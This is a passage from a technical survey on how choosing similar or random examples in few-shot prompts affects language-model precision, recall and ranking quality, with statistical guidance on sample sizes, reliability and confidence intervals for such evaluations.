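In results from Hannan and colleagues, similar examples mainly changed how often one model answered "yes", but helped another distinguish vulnerable programs from safe ones. Half of the 90 C and C++ programs in SVEN are vulnerable. Gemma flagged about 70 of the 90 with random examples and about 19 with similar ones. Its accuracy was near chance in both cases, at 51% and 47%, so the 59-point fall in recall mostly reflects fewer "yes" answers. On the Python programs, similar examples reduced Qwen's missed flaws from about 22 to 11 and its false alarms from about 8 to 5. A change in how often Qwen answered "yes" could not by itself have reduced both kinds of error.

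The same study shows that F1 can mislead when the threshold moves. Another of its methods filled the prompt with programs the model had misclassified, and Qwen then flagged every program as vulnerable on four of the five test sets. Where half the programs are vulnerable, this gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Similar examples gave Qwen an F1 of 0.075 on the C and C++ programs, so the method that made it flag every program appeared far better.

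When a change in examples reduces one kind of error and increases the other, the yes-or-no answers alone aren't enough to tell what happened. One solution is to calculate precision and recall at every possible cut-off on the model's probabilities. Plotting these pairs produces the precision–recall curve. The area under the curve (AUPRC) is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the share of positives in the test set for a random one. Adding a constant to every score leaves the area unchanged because the order stays the same.

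Suppose a model ranks six articles by how likely they are to belong in a literature review, and two of them do. The relevant articles come first and third in one ranking, and first and second in another. The second ranking is better, but if the model flags the top four articles, precision is 0.50 and recall is 1 for both. A common way to estimate the area under the precision-recall curve is to average the precision at the position of each relevant article. This gives (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83 for the first ranking and (1/1 + 2/2)/2 = 1 for the second.

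*Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* reported a similar result. Four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters classified article abstracts by whether they belonged in 15 reviews of drug research. Experts had accepted between 2.2% and 34.5% of the abstracts, depending on the review, and there were 16,483 abstracts in total. The score was the probability that the model's first word would be "yes" rather than "no", with a cut-off of 0.5. The table shows averages over the models and reviews, with three examples in each few-shot prompt. The results for similar examples cover three encoders.

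| Examples in the prompt | Precision | Recall | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.236 | 0.922 | 0.363 |
| Random | 0.238 | 0.916 | 0.357 |
| Similar | 0.235–0.237 | 0.929–0.937 | 0.468–0.476 |
| Similar, with fixed labels | 0.224 | 0.947 | 0.384 |

Replacing random examples with similar ones barely changed precision and raised recall by one or two points, but it raised the area by at least 11 points. All three encoders beat random selection on all 15 reviews. The gain ranged from 1 point on the review of drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder to 24 points on the review of oestrogens. Random examples did no better than no examples, so the benefit on this task came from the similarity of the examples.

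Precision and recall did not show the improvement because the cut-off was too low. The models answered "yes" to most abstracts, including many that the experts had rejected. In the most extreme case, Mistral 7B, recall was above 0.99 with both random and similar examples, and precision was about 0.19, which is what the model would get by accepting every abstract. Yet the area under its curve rose from 0.340 with random examples to about 0.45 with similar ones. The similar examples made its ranking much better, but nearly all its scores stayed above the 0.5 cut-off.

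A user with some labelled data could benefit from the better ranking by choosing a higher cut-off. A comparison with naive Bayes, a much simpler classifier trained on word counts, shows how much the cut-off matters. At its default setting, naive Bayes had a precision of 0.449 and a recall of 0.648, so it seems to behave very differently from the language models. But its area was 0.499, only slightly above the language models' 0.476 with the best encoder.

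This analysis needs the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers. When the study was written, GPT-4.1 was the latest OpenAI series whose API supplied them. Asking the models to rate each abstract from 0 to 5 instead worked less well. Without examples, the ratings gave an average area of 0.257, compared with 0.362 for the probabilities.

### Balancing the labels

When a label is rare, the prompt may contain no examples of it, whether they are chosen at random or by similarity. A common remedy is to choose the same number of examples for each label. This should raise recall on the rare label, because the prompt then shows what such items look like and that the label is a possible answer. It can also lower precision if the model treats the label as more common than it is.

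Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues, in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, tested this with tweets that express anger, sadness, joy or optimism. Only 123 of the 1,421 test tweets (8.7%) were optimistic. If the pool has the same proportions, four random examples include no optimistic tweet about 70% of the time, and 12 include none about 34% of the time. Balanced prompts had one, two or three examples of each emotion and were compared with random prompts that had the same total number of examples.

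Balancing raised F1 on the optimistic tweets from 0.568 to 0.618 with Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.439 to 0.497 with Mixtral 8x7B. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, it rose only from 0.619 to 0.628. Putting the optimistic examples last in the prompt, next to the test tweet, raised all three scores by about another 0.01. Szczęsny and colleagues aimed to improve recall, but they report only F1 for this class, so the gain may have come from recall, precision or both. They also drew the examples at random within each emotion, so their results don't show how balancing affects prompts whose examples are chosen by similarity.

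*Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* tests that combination. In the version with fixed labels, every prompt included the two most similar rejected abstracts and the most similar accepted one. Accepted abstracts therefore made up a third of the examples, compared with 19% of the average dataset. Compared with ordinary similarity selection using the same encoder, recall rose from 0.937 to 0.947 and precision fell from 0.237 to 0.224. The change was larger with Llama 3.1 8B, whose precision fell from 0.244 to 0.204. With Llama 3.1 70B, the change was slight and in the opposite direction.

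Fixing the labels also removed about three-quarters of the improvement in ranking from similarity. The area under the curve fell from 0.470 to 0.384, which is 0.027 above random selection. This drop probably occurred because the neighbours' labels were informative. An abstract probably belongs in the review if its three nearest neighbours were all accepted, and probably doesn't if they were all rejected. The model can't use this clue when every prompt has one accepted and two rejected abstracts.

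The experiment doesn't prove this, because fixing the labels also changed the order of the examples. The rejected abstracts always came first, whereas ordinary selection put the most similar example first. A test that balanced the labels but kept the examples in order of similarity would separate the two effects.

Balancing may be worthwhile if a rare label would otherwise be missing from almost every prompt, as with the optimistic tweets. It is less attractive when the neighbours' labels carry useful information about each test input, because balancing discards that information. Lowering the cut-off can then raise recall while keeping it.

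In the NASA documents used by Alturayeif and colleagues, true links are so rare that four random pairs would include none about 85% of the time. They therefore used equal numbers of true and false links in their few-shot prompts. Among the selection methods they compared, balancing the labels this way and choosing examples that differed from one another was particularly effective. They judged methods mainly by F2, which weights recall more heavily than precision, so a method that finds more true links can score higher even if it also reports more false ones.

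### Examples that resemble another example

Some studies of "similar examples" measure similarity to something other than the test input. In *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning*, Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco (2026) studied relation extraction, the task of deciding how two things named in a sentence are related, such as whether a person is a company's director or was born in a certain city. The model starts with one labelled sentence for each relation, called the support sentence. Chakma and colleagues then added four or nine more examples, chosen or written to resemble the support sentence, without regard to the test sentence.

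The table gives precision, then recall, with four added examples. FS-FewRel and FS-TACRED are the two test collections. SBERT is the Sentence-BERT encoder from earlier sections. The last row uses examples whose grammar and wording link the two names in a similar way, with one taken from each of several groups for variety.

| Added examples | FS-FewRel, Qwen3 4B | FS-FewRel, Qwen3 14B | FS-TACRED, Qwen3 4B | FS-TACRED, Qwen3 14B |
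|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 / 26.4 | 43.5 / 42.3 | 28.7 / 17.8 | 31.6 / 40.3 |
| Paraphrases of the support sentence | 44.3 / 13.4 | 42.6 / 48.8 | 30.8 / 8.6 | 42.5 / 24.7 |
| Nearest sentences by SBERT | 43.3 / 22.4 | 43.7 / 43.0 | 24.5 / 15.4 | 31.1 / 36.0 |
| Varied sentences with a similar link | 39.1 / 33.0 | 40.3 / 47.1 | 22.8 / 28.5 | 29.5 / 46.3 |

With sentences chosen by SBERT, the smaller model gained 1.6 points of precision on FS-FewRel and lost 4.0 points of recall, while the larger model barely changed. This is weak evidence that similar examples generally raise a small model's precision and lower its recall, because on FS-TACRED the same method lowered both measures for both models. The gain in precision on FS-FewRel is also about the size of the variation between test sets (standard deviations of 1.4 points without added examples and 0.9 with them), though the loss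 of recall is larger.

Many of the SBERT sentences also didn't express the right relation. For example, one support sentence illustrates the relation between a company and one of its senior people by quoting a company director on redundancy pay. SBERT found sentences about layoffs and public-sector pay, including one about a firm hiring another firm's former staff. These shared the topic but not the relation, yet the prompt presented them as correct examples. The fall in precision and recall may therefore be due more to incorrect examples than to their similarity.

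Paraphrases, which kept the relation and stayed very close to the support sentence, raised precision and lowered recall in three of the four columns, by as much as 15.6 points for the larger model on FS-TACRED. Varied sentences raised recall and lowered precision in all four. Five versions of one sentence may lead a model to predict the relation only in sentences like it, whereas varied examples may lead it to predict the relation in more forms. This explanation depends on how similar the examples are to each other, which can change even when their average similarity to the test input stays the same.

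In *Automated Skill Decomposition Meets Expert Ontologies*, Le and Abel (2025) asked models to break broad job skills into narrower ones, using examples with a suitable level of detail. Examples generally made the output more consistent, but poorly matched examples could make very large models cover less of the correct list. Le and Abel describe this as a trade-off between precision and recall.

### What adding examples does

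Many papers compare a few-shot prompt with a zero-shot prompt and report that examples improved precision or recall. This comparison measures the effect of including examples, regardless of how similar they are to the test input. The direction of that effect also varies between models and tasks.

In the tests by Hannan and colleagues, Qwen reported almost no flaws on DiverseVul, PrimeVul and the C and C++ programs when given no examples. Adding twenty random examples raised its recall from about zero to 30%, 23% and 42%, respectively. The same change made GPT-5 mini report fewer flaws on DiverseVul, where its recall fell from 62.7% to 36.7% and its precision rose by only a point.

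The number of examples can reverse the effect. In the biomedical study, one similar example lowered Llama 3.1 8B's recall from 0.918 to 0.758 and raised its precision from 0.243 to 0.306. With three examples, recall rose to 0.935 and precision fell to 0.240. The area under the curve rose throughout, from 0.366 to 0.470 and then 0.490. The model's ranking therefore kept improving with the second and third examples, which precision and recall alone would not show.

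Alturayeif and colleagues found that random examples mainly lowered precision. Without examples, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.59. Over five random sets of two examples, precision averaged 0.42 and recall 0.58. With six examples per set, the averages were 0.46 and 0.62. Half of the examples in each set were true links, a much higher proportion than in the data, which may have led the model to report too many links.

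Small changes in wording had effects of a similar size. While developing the prompt, Alturayeif and colleagues changed "fulfills" to "directly fulfills" in the question of whether a design element fulfills a requirement. This raised precision from 0.38 to 0.49 and left recall at 0.56. Telling the model that the documents came from an aerospace system raised recall from 0.69 to 0.78 and lowered precision from 0.55 to 0.49. When prompts differ in both their instructions and their examples, it is impossible to tell which change was responsible.

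Results also depend on which random examples are chosen. In the final test, one set of four random examples gave GPT-4o mini a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.50, while another gave 0.41 and 0.69. Both sets had two true and two false links. The test contained only about 18 true links, so finding one more would raise recall by nearly 0.06, and both measures are very uncertain. Suppose that similar examples had scored 0.48 for precision and 0.60 for recall. They would seem to raise recall and lower precision compared with the first random set, but do the reverse compared with the second.

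## What can a small test set show about the effect of similarity?

A small test set makes the effect of similarity hard to measure, but it does not consistently make the effect look weaker. If similarity and accuracy have a correlation of 0.3 on a large test set and 0.05 on a small one, the difference may be due to chance, and another test set of the same small size could as easily give 0.55. Correlations do shrink towards zero when each score is based on only a few trials, or when the examples barely differ in similarity. Both problems are common in small experiments, so their effect is easy to mistake for the effect of having few data points.

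### Few data points

A data point can be one test input, with a measure of how similar its examples are to it and a record of whether the model answered correctly. It can also be one set of examples, with its average similarity to the test inputs and the model's score on them. Either way, the number of points determines how precisely the correlation can be estimated. In the table, a correlation counts as detected if it is statistically significant at the 5% level.

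| Data points | 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.30 | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.16 to 0.66 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 86% |
| 200 | 0.17 to 0.42 | 99% |

The intervals narrow as the number of points grows, but the typical result hardly changes. Small samples bias the correlation slightly towards zero. With 20 points, this lowers an average correlation of 0.300 to about 0.293.

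The number of points that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r is about

n = 3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

This comes to 85 points for a correlation of 0.3, 194 for 0.2 and 783 for 0.1. Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of points needed.

If researchers publish only significant results, small studies will make the relation look too strong. With 20 points, a correlation has to exceed 0.44 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.3, every significant positive result overstates it.

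### Noisy scores

When each data point is itself a score, part of the variation between scores is chance. The share that reflects real differences is called the reliability. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate the writing of language learners, defines a version of it for scores that people want to rank or correlate:

reliability = variance of the real differences / (variance of the real differences + variance of the errors that change the ranking)

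If an encoder computes similarity without error, the correlation to expect is

observed r ≈ true r × √reliability

Suppose the true accuracies of many example sets have a standard deviation of 5 points around 70%, and each set gets its own 50 test inputs. Chance adds error with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so the reliability is 0.37, meaning that true differences between sets account for 37% of the variance in measured accuracy. A true correlation of 0.40 between similarity and accuracy will appear as about 0.24. With 500 test inputs per set, the reliability is 0.86 and the correlation appears as about 0.37.

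In this design, a small test set weakens the observed relation between similarity and score. Testing more sets of examples only gives a more precise estimate of the weakened value. Scoring every set on the same test inputs helps, because a hard input then lowers all the scores together.

The problem is worse when each data point is a single right-or-wrong answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance in that chance between questions is 1/12, and the average variance from answering a question once is 1/6. The reliability is therefore 1/3, and a true correlation of 0.30 appears as 0.17, however many questions the test contains. Averaging ten answers to each question raises the reliability to 0.83 and the observed correlation to 0.27.

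### A narrow range of similarity

A correlation also shrinks when the examples in a study are all about equally similar to their test inputs. If the study covers a fraction u of the usual spread in similarity, and the relation is otherwise the same, the correlation becomes

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If similarity has half its usual spread, a correlation of 0.30 falls to 0.16, and with a quarter of the spread it falls to 0.08. The spread can narrow when every prompt contains only the nearest examples from a large pool, or when all the examples come from one narrow task. Small size alone doesn't narrow the spread, but small test sets are often specialised, and their inputs may be much alike.

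Comparing the closest examples with the farthest does the opposite. It widens the range and so makes the relation easier to detect.

### How much the robot experiment could have missed

In the robot experiment by Li and colleagues, the results are noisy and the range of similarity is narrow, because every recording already showed the right task. The rank correlations between the similarity of a set of recordings and the robot's success with it averaged 0.10 over seven tasks, and each correlation had a standard error of about 0.13. Only one, at 0.33, was more than two standard errors from zero. The seven values vary about as much as they would by chance, so they give little reason to think that similarity matters more for some tasks than for others.

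Each success rate came from 10 attempts. If a set truly succeeds 70% of the time, its measured rate has a standard deviation of 14.5 points, and two equally good sets could easily score 60% and 80%. Success rates ranged from 30% to 100%, which Li and colleagues at first took as a sign that the choice of recordings was decisive. They withdrew this conclusion after calculating that chance could account for 73% to 100% of the variance.

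That leaves a reliability between 0 and 0.27. The table shows how large the true correlation would have to be to appear as 0.10.

| Reliability of the success rates | True correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 |

As the reliability approaches zero, the correction divides by a number close to zero, which is probably why Li and colleagues found their corrected correlations unstable. The average correlation of 0.10 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.23 based on the spread across the seven tasks. Even at a reliability of 0.27, the upper end corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.45. The experiment is therefore compatible with either no relation or a moderate one.

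The calculation may overstate the noise because it treats the 10 attempts as interchangeable. Every set started from the same 10 positions, and some may have been easier than others. If the robot always succeeded from five of them and succeeded 40% of the time from the other five, the standard deviation would be 11 points instead of 14.5.

Another of their results allows a rough check. They scored each recording's usefulness twice, once from the first five starting positions and once from the last five, and the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.14. The standard formula for combining two halves of a test gives the full scores a reliability of 2 × 0.14 / (1 + 0.14), or about 0.25. If the success rates of whole sets are about as reliable, the best guess for the true correlation is about 0.2. The direct comparison of similar and random recordings, with 760 attempts for each,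 is better evidence on whether selecting by similarity helps.

Patterns across tasks were even less stable. Li and colleagues list six interpretations that further measurements overturned, most of them based on trends seen in only three tasks. One was that the correlations predicted the tasks on which similar recordings would beat random ones. It rested on a correlation of 0.999, which fell to 0.925 and then 0.837 as they added tasks. For sets of ten recordings, it changed sign. With only three points, two unrelated quantities have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time.

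### Comparing two prompts on the same questions

Most studies compare two ways of choosing examples instead of calculating a correlation. In the 100-question test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3 scored 46% with the closest examples and 31% with the farthest. If the two scores came from unrelated questions, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 100 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 100) = 0.068

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 2 to 28 points. The closest examples were probably better, but their advantage could have been trivial or very large.

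GPT-3 answered the same 100 questions with both prompts, though, so a paired comparison would be more precise. It would use only the questions that GPT-3 got right with one prompt and wrong with the other, since the rest don't help show which prompt is better. Liu and colleagues report only the totals, which don't show how many such questions there were.

| Right only with the closest examples | Right only with the farthest examples | 95% interval for the gap |
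|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 8 to 22 points |
| 20 | 5 | 6 to 24 points |
| 25 | 10 | 4 to 26 points |
| 32 | 17 | 2 to 28 points |

The last row approximates the case where success with one prompt is unrelated to success with the other. In practice the two are usually correlated, because some questions are hard with any prompt. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that, as a rule of thumb on many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference on one question is about p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. If this also holds for two prompts given to one model, the interval for GPT-3 is about 5 to 25 points.

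Similar examples usually beat random ones by much less than 15 points, and the gain averaged about 6 points in the tests by Kweon and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 66%, a study needs about 1,010 questions per prompt if it ignores the pairing, or about 510 if it uses the pairing and the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5.

Miller gives a general formula for paired comparisons, which for an 80% chance at the 5% level is

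n = 7.85 × v / d²

Here d is the gap to detect and v is the variance of the difference on a single question. Miller calculates that 969 questions are enough to detect a gap of 3 points in his example, but he sets v at 1/9 by mistake. The variances of 1/12 and the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes give a v of 1/12, which lowers the number to about 727. His conclusion that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable, since real answers are usually noisier than in this example.

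Asking each question several times also helps. Wang separates prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions in the test. Averaging repeated answers reduces only prediction noise, but that is usually the larger of the two when two models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap between two models typically has to be 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8 points with it. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough.

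All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. When several questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this dependence raised the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark from 0.44 to 1.34. Similarity selection could create a milder dependence, because related test inputs often get the same examples.

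### Precision and recall rest on fewer items

In the invented food-poisoning test, the model's accuracy with random examples was 0.80 over the 100 reviews, with a margin of error of about 0.08. The margins are wider for recall (0.75 ± 0.19), which depends only on the 20 real reports, and for precision (0.50 ± 0.18), which depends only on the 30 flagged reviews. The 65 ordinary reviews that the model correctly did not flag narrow the margin for accuracy but don't affect the other two.

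With mostly positive neighbours in the prompt, the model found 18 reports instead of 15. Even if it found three new ones and lost none, an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.25. No improvement in recall could be significant here, because the p-value would be 0.06 even if the model found all five reports it had missed and lost none.

Estimating a recall of 0.75 with a margin of error of 0.05 requires about 290 real positives. If one in five reviews is a real report, that means about 1,440 reviews. If positives are as rare as the true links in the NASA documents, it means about 7,500 pairs, but those documents contain only 1,166.

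The usual margin of error is unreliable in small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. If a model gets all 20 questions on a test right, the usual formula gives a margin of zero. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, were also too narrow.

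For a single proportion, such as accuracy or recall, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 15 reports out of 20, this gives an interval of 0.53 to 0.89, instead of the usual 0.56 to 0.94. For 20 out of 20, it gives 0.84 to 1.

F1 needs another method because it isn't a simple average over items. Bowyer and colleagues suggest this one:

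1. Count the true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, and add 1 to each count.
2. Use these counts to draw a few thousand plausible sets of true proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates proportions that add up to 1.
3. Calculate F1 for each draw.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the invented food-poisoning test, random examples gave an F1 of 0.60, with an interval of about 0.43 to 0.73. Near-miss negatives raised F1 to 0.70, which is inside that interval.

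### How many test inputs are enough?

*Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues, 2026) measured how scores vary between small test sets. Two fine-tuned models, used without prompting, had to decide how two sentences are related in meaning, in 16 African languages. The models were scored on random samples of 50 to 500 test items. The spread in accuracy fell steeply at first and levelled off at about 300 items, which the paper recommends as a minimum. Average accuracy settled to within half a point at sample sizes from 200 to more than 500, depending on the language and model.

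The standard error of measured accuracy shrinks gradually as the test set grows, with no threshold at 300 items. If accuracy is around 60%, the standard error is 6.9 points with 50 items, 3.5 with 200 and 2.8 with 300. Even with 300 items, the 95% margin of error is 5.5 points, nearly as large as the average gain from similar examples.

Samples from one test set also become more alike as they grow, because they share more items. Suppose the test set has 600 items and a sample never includes the same item twice. The scores of 500-item samples then have a spread of only 0.9 points, but the uncertainty about the model's score on new items is 2.2 points. The spread between samples therefore makes large samples look more precise than they are.

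In some languages, accuracy fell as the samples grew, and Tiwari and colleagues also conclude from this that small test sets overestimate accuracy. But the expected accuracy on a random sample doesn't depend on its size. Their small samples may have been easier by chance, or the sampling may not have been fully random.

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, studied the number of examples, not their similarity, but their results show that 200 test inputs can be enough to detect large effects. Five models sorted 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight examples in the prompt. Two examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 from 0.525 to 0.866 and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.907 to 0.635.

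Smaller gains were not significant. GPT-4o mini rose from 0.845 with no examples to 0.897 with eight (p = 0.12), and Gemini Flash Lite rose from 0.886 to 0.922 with two (p = 0.23). Dwivedi and Soni estimate that detecting a gain of 0.04 to 0.05 would take at least 700 articles. A calculation that treats F1 like accuracy and ignores the pairing gives a similar number for a gain of 0.05 and closer to 900 for 0.04.

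Their p-values are also close to what an unpaired comparison would give, so a paired test might have detected more with the same 200 articles. However, for these two models they tried five numbers of examples and tested only the best one, which favours lucky results. Correcting for multiple comparisons can change many conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, re-analysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction.

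A larger test set doesn't correct systematic errors. Dwivedi and Soni's first program for reading the models' answers missed many correct ones, which gave Llama 3.3 70B an F1 of 0.256 with five examples. After they fixed the program, the same model scored 0.785.

### Which examples, and which test inputs?

Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set of examples for each prompt length, so their intervals account for the choice of articles but not the choice of examples. Llama 4 Scout's F1 was 0.877 with no examples, 0.695 with one, 0.820 with two and 0.704 with three. A different single example might have given a very different result. Dwivedi and Soni acknowledge this, suggesting that the model was reacting to particular examples more than to their number.

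Landolsi and Kahl (2024), in *Tiny models from tiny data*, derived a formula that separates the two sources of uncertainty. They were working on image classification, but the mathematics also applies to prompts. Suppose that a researcher draws P sets of examples at random and tests each on Q new test inputs. If a is the average accuracy and s is the standard deviation of true accuracy between sets, the variance of the measured average is

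(1/P) × (a(1 − a)/Q + (1 − 1/Q) × s²)

The table gives the standard deviation of the result for an average accuracy of 80% and a spread of 3 points between sets.

| Sets of examples | Test inputs per set | Total answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 4.1 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 1.3 points |

Ten sets with 20 test inputs each give a slightly more precise average than one set with 2,000, and take a tenth of the work. With only one set, the standard deviation can't fall below 3 points, however many test inputs are used. The measured average is unbiased in every row, even when the test is small.

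A spread of 3 points is realistic. When Liu and colleagues repeated random selection five times on the IMDB film reviews, the standard deviation was 2.74 points, even though each run covered 25,000 reviews. If each run had drawn new examples for every review, the standard deviation would have been about 0.2 points, so each run probably used the same few examples throughout.

The order of the examples adds to the uncertainty. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each on the same 500 test inputs. They used GPT-5 nano and open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.3 points when the examples changed and 2.0 points when only their order changed. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. If a study lists similar examples from nearest to farthest but random ones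 in arbitrary order, an effect of order could therefore look like an effect of similarity.

Some designs mix these sources of variation. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025), each of five random seeds determined both the 200 test inputs and the five examples, so the spread between seeds doesn't show how much variation came from each. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses the same ten sets of examples for all test inputs, which is better for measuring the effect of the examples. But it scores only one answer per prompt, so, as the paper notes, the spread also includes randomness in the model's answers.

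Repeating each prompt shows how much the results vary from run to run. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which analyses benchmarks where a language model grades the answers, uses three runs because a single run can't show this variation. Alturayeif and colleagues ran each of five random sets of examples five times, and performance varied by 0.03 to 0.08. Some sets did better than a prompt with no examples and others did worse, so a study with a single random set could have found either that examples help or that they hurt.

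Bragg, Cohan and colleagues had already argued for using several draws in *FLEX* (2021). They noted that the original GPT-3 tests used only one draw of examples, and they chose 90 for their own benchmark to balance precision against computation. They also recommended giving every method the same draws and publishing the result for each draw, so that others could make paired comparisons.

Similarity selection involves no random draw, so the same candidate pool and encoder always give the same examples. Repeated runs can therefore agree almost perfectly and make the result look certain, even though a different pool would supply different examples. To measure how much the result depends on the pool, researchers could draw several candidate pools from their labelled data and use each one for both similar and random selection, with the same test inputs throughout.

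## What does a few-shot score say about general capability?

Suppose a language model scores 82% on a test when each prompt contains examples similar to the test input. The model may have learned the task from the examples, in which case its ability should carry over to new inputs, even ones unlike the examples. It may instead have reused the answers of the closest examples. Or it may already have been able to do the task, and the examples showed it which task was meant and how to write the answer.

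The table shows invented scores for one model of each kind. The full instructions describe the task and the answer format in detail. The dissimilar examples show the same task, but with inputs unlike the test input.

| Condition | Learns from the examples | Reuses nearby answers | Already has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, brief prompt | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| No examples, full instructions | 50% | 50% | 80% |
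| Dissimilar examples | 78% | 50% | 80% |
| Similar examples | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | 60% | 81% | 60% |

All three models score 82% with similar examples, so that score alone can't distinguish them. With less similar examples, the model that reuses answers drops to about its score without examples, or lower if it repeats an unsuitable answer. The model that learns from examples loses only a little, as long as the examples still show everything the test input depends on. The model that already had the ability hardly changes, but it also does well with full instructions and no examples.

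Reusing earlier answers can be what a user wants. A help desk that gets the same questions every day, for example, needs a system that finds the right earlier answer. But the score then depends on the candidate pool as much as on the model, and it won't carry over to questions the pool doesn't cover.

### Evidence for learning and for existing ability

Some models learn rules that apply beyond their examples. If the examples show that 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 6, a model that has learned to triple the input will output 30 for 10, while one that copies the nearest example's answer will output 6. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on linear functions. The networks could learn any linear function from examples if the training functions were varied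 enough, but otherwise could learn only functions similar to those in training.

*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) reports a related result for a world model, which predicts the next state of a simulated environment after an action. The model was trained on the environment's mechanisms one at a time, then tested on unseen pairs of them. It predicted the correct next state 31.6% of the time without examples and 69.3% with 256 recorded actions and their outcomes in its context. In a separate test with unseen settings of the mechanisms, it beat a baseline that retrieved recorded outcomes using the same encoder and context, so it was doing more than retrieval.

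The same model had trouble with a new rule in which a gate blocks sideways movement. Examples raised its overall accuracy but lowered its accuracy on moves the gate should have blocked, because the model often predicted movement through the gate. An increase in average accuracy can therefore hide a failure to learn the new rule. Neither experiment involved a language model, so they show that learning from examples is possible, but not how much of a language model's score it explains.

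A theoretical result more directly supports the view that few-shot prompting draws on abilities the model already has. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) analysed models whose training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks. They proved that, under mild assumptions, such a model can pick up one of these tasks efficiently from examples, and that the examples serve more to identify the task than to teach it.

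Later tests of reasoning gave similar results. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared several ways of retrieving eight worked examples. Most models scored no higher with the examples than without them on most datasets, and changing the number of examples rarely helped. The paper concludes that, for strong models, worked examples mainly show the format of the answer.

A few-shot score can also understate what a model can do. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, compares prompts with three examples and none. The examples improved question answering and summarising for most models, but scores on mathematical and scientific reasoning were notably worse. A likely reason is that the examples gave only final answers, which led the models to skip the reasoning they would otherwise have written out.

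### The nearest-neighbour baseline

A nearest-neighbour baseline measures the score a system could get just by reusing answers from similar examples. In their GPT-3 experiments, Liu and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier without GPT-3 for the film reviews. For factual questions, the baseline repeated the answer to the closest question in the pool, and for tables, it repeated the closest example's sentence.

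| Task and encoder | Nearest neighbour alone | GPT-3, random examples | GPT-3, similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, plain encoder | 50.20 | 87.95 | 91.99 |
| IMDB, encoder trained on SST-2 | 92.46 | 87.95 | 93.43 |
| Natural Questions, plain encoder | 24.0 | 28.6 | 40.0 |
| WebQuestions, plain encoder | 23.9 | 41.0 | 47.7 |
| TriviaQA, plain encoder | 26.2 | 59.2 | 57.5 |
| ToTTo (BLEU), plain encoder | 14.1 | 28.4 | 40.3 |

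On IMDB, where half the reviews are positive, the baseline with the plain encoder did no better than guessing. The neighbours' labels contained almost no information about the test review, so GPT-3 could not have reached 92% by copying them and must have classified the reviews from their own text. Since its training data included huge amounts of online opinion, GPT-3 most likely already had this ability.

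The result is very different with an encoder trained on the labels of SST-2, the source of the examples. This encoder had learned to place positive sentences near other positive ones, and a simple vote among the neighbours, without GPT-3, scored 92.46%. Adding GPT-3 raised the score to 93.43%, or about 240 more correct answers on the 25,000 reviews. The higher score is therefore weak evidence of GPT-3's ability, because the vote alone does almost as well.

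GPT-3 may have reached the same answers without copying, since it scored nearly as well when the neighbours' labels were useless. Total scores can't show whether it copied. To find out, one would have to compare the two methods review by review, as Narnoli and Surdeanu did with newer models, or change the neighbours' labels and see whether GPT-3's answers change too.

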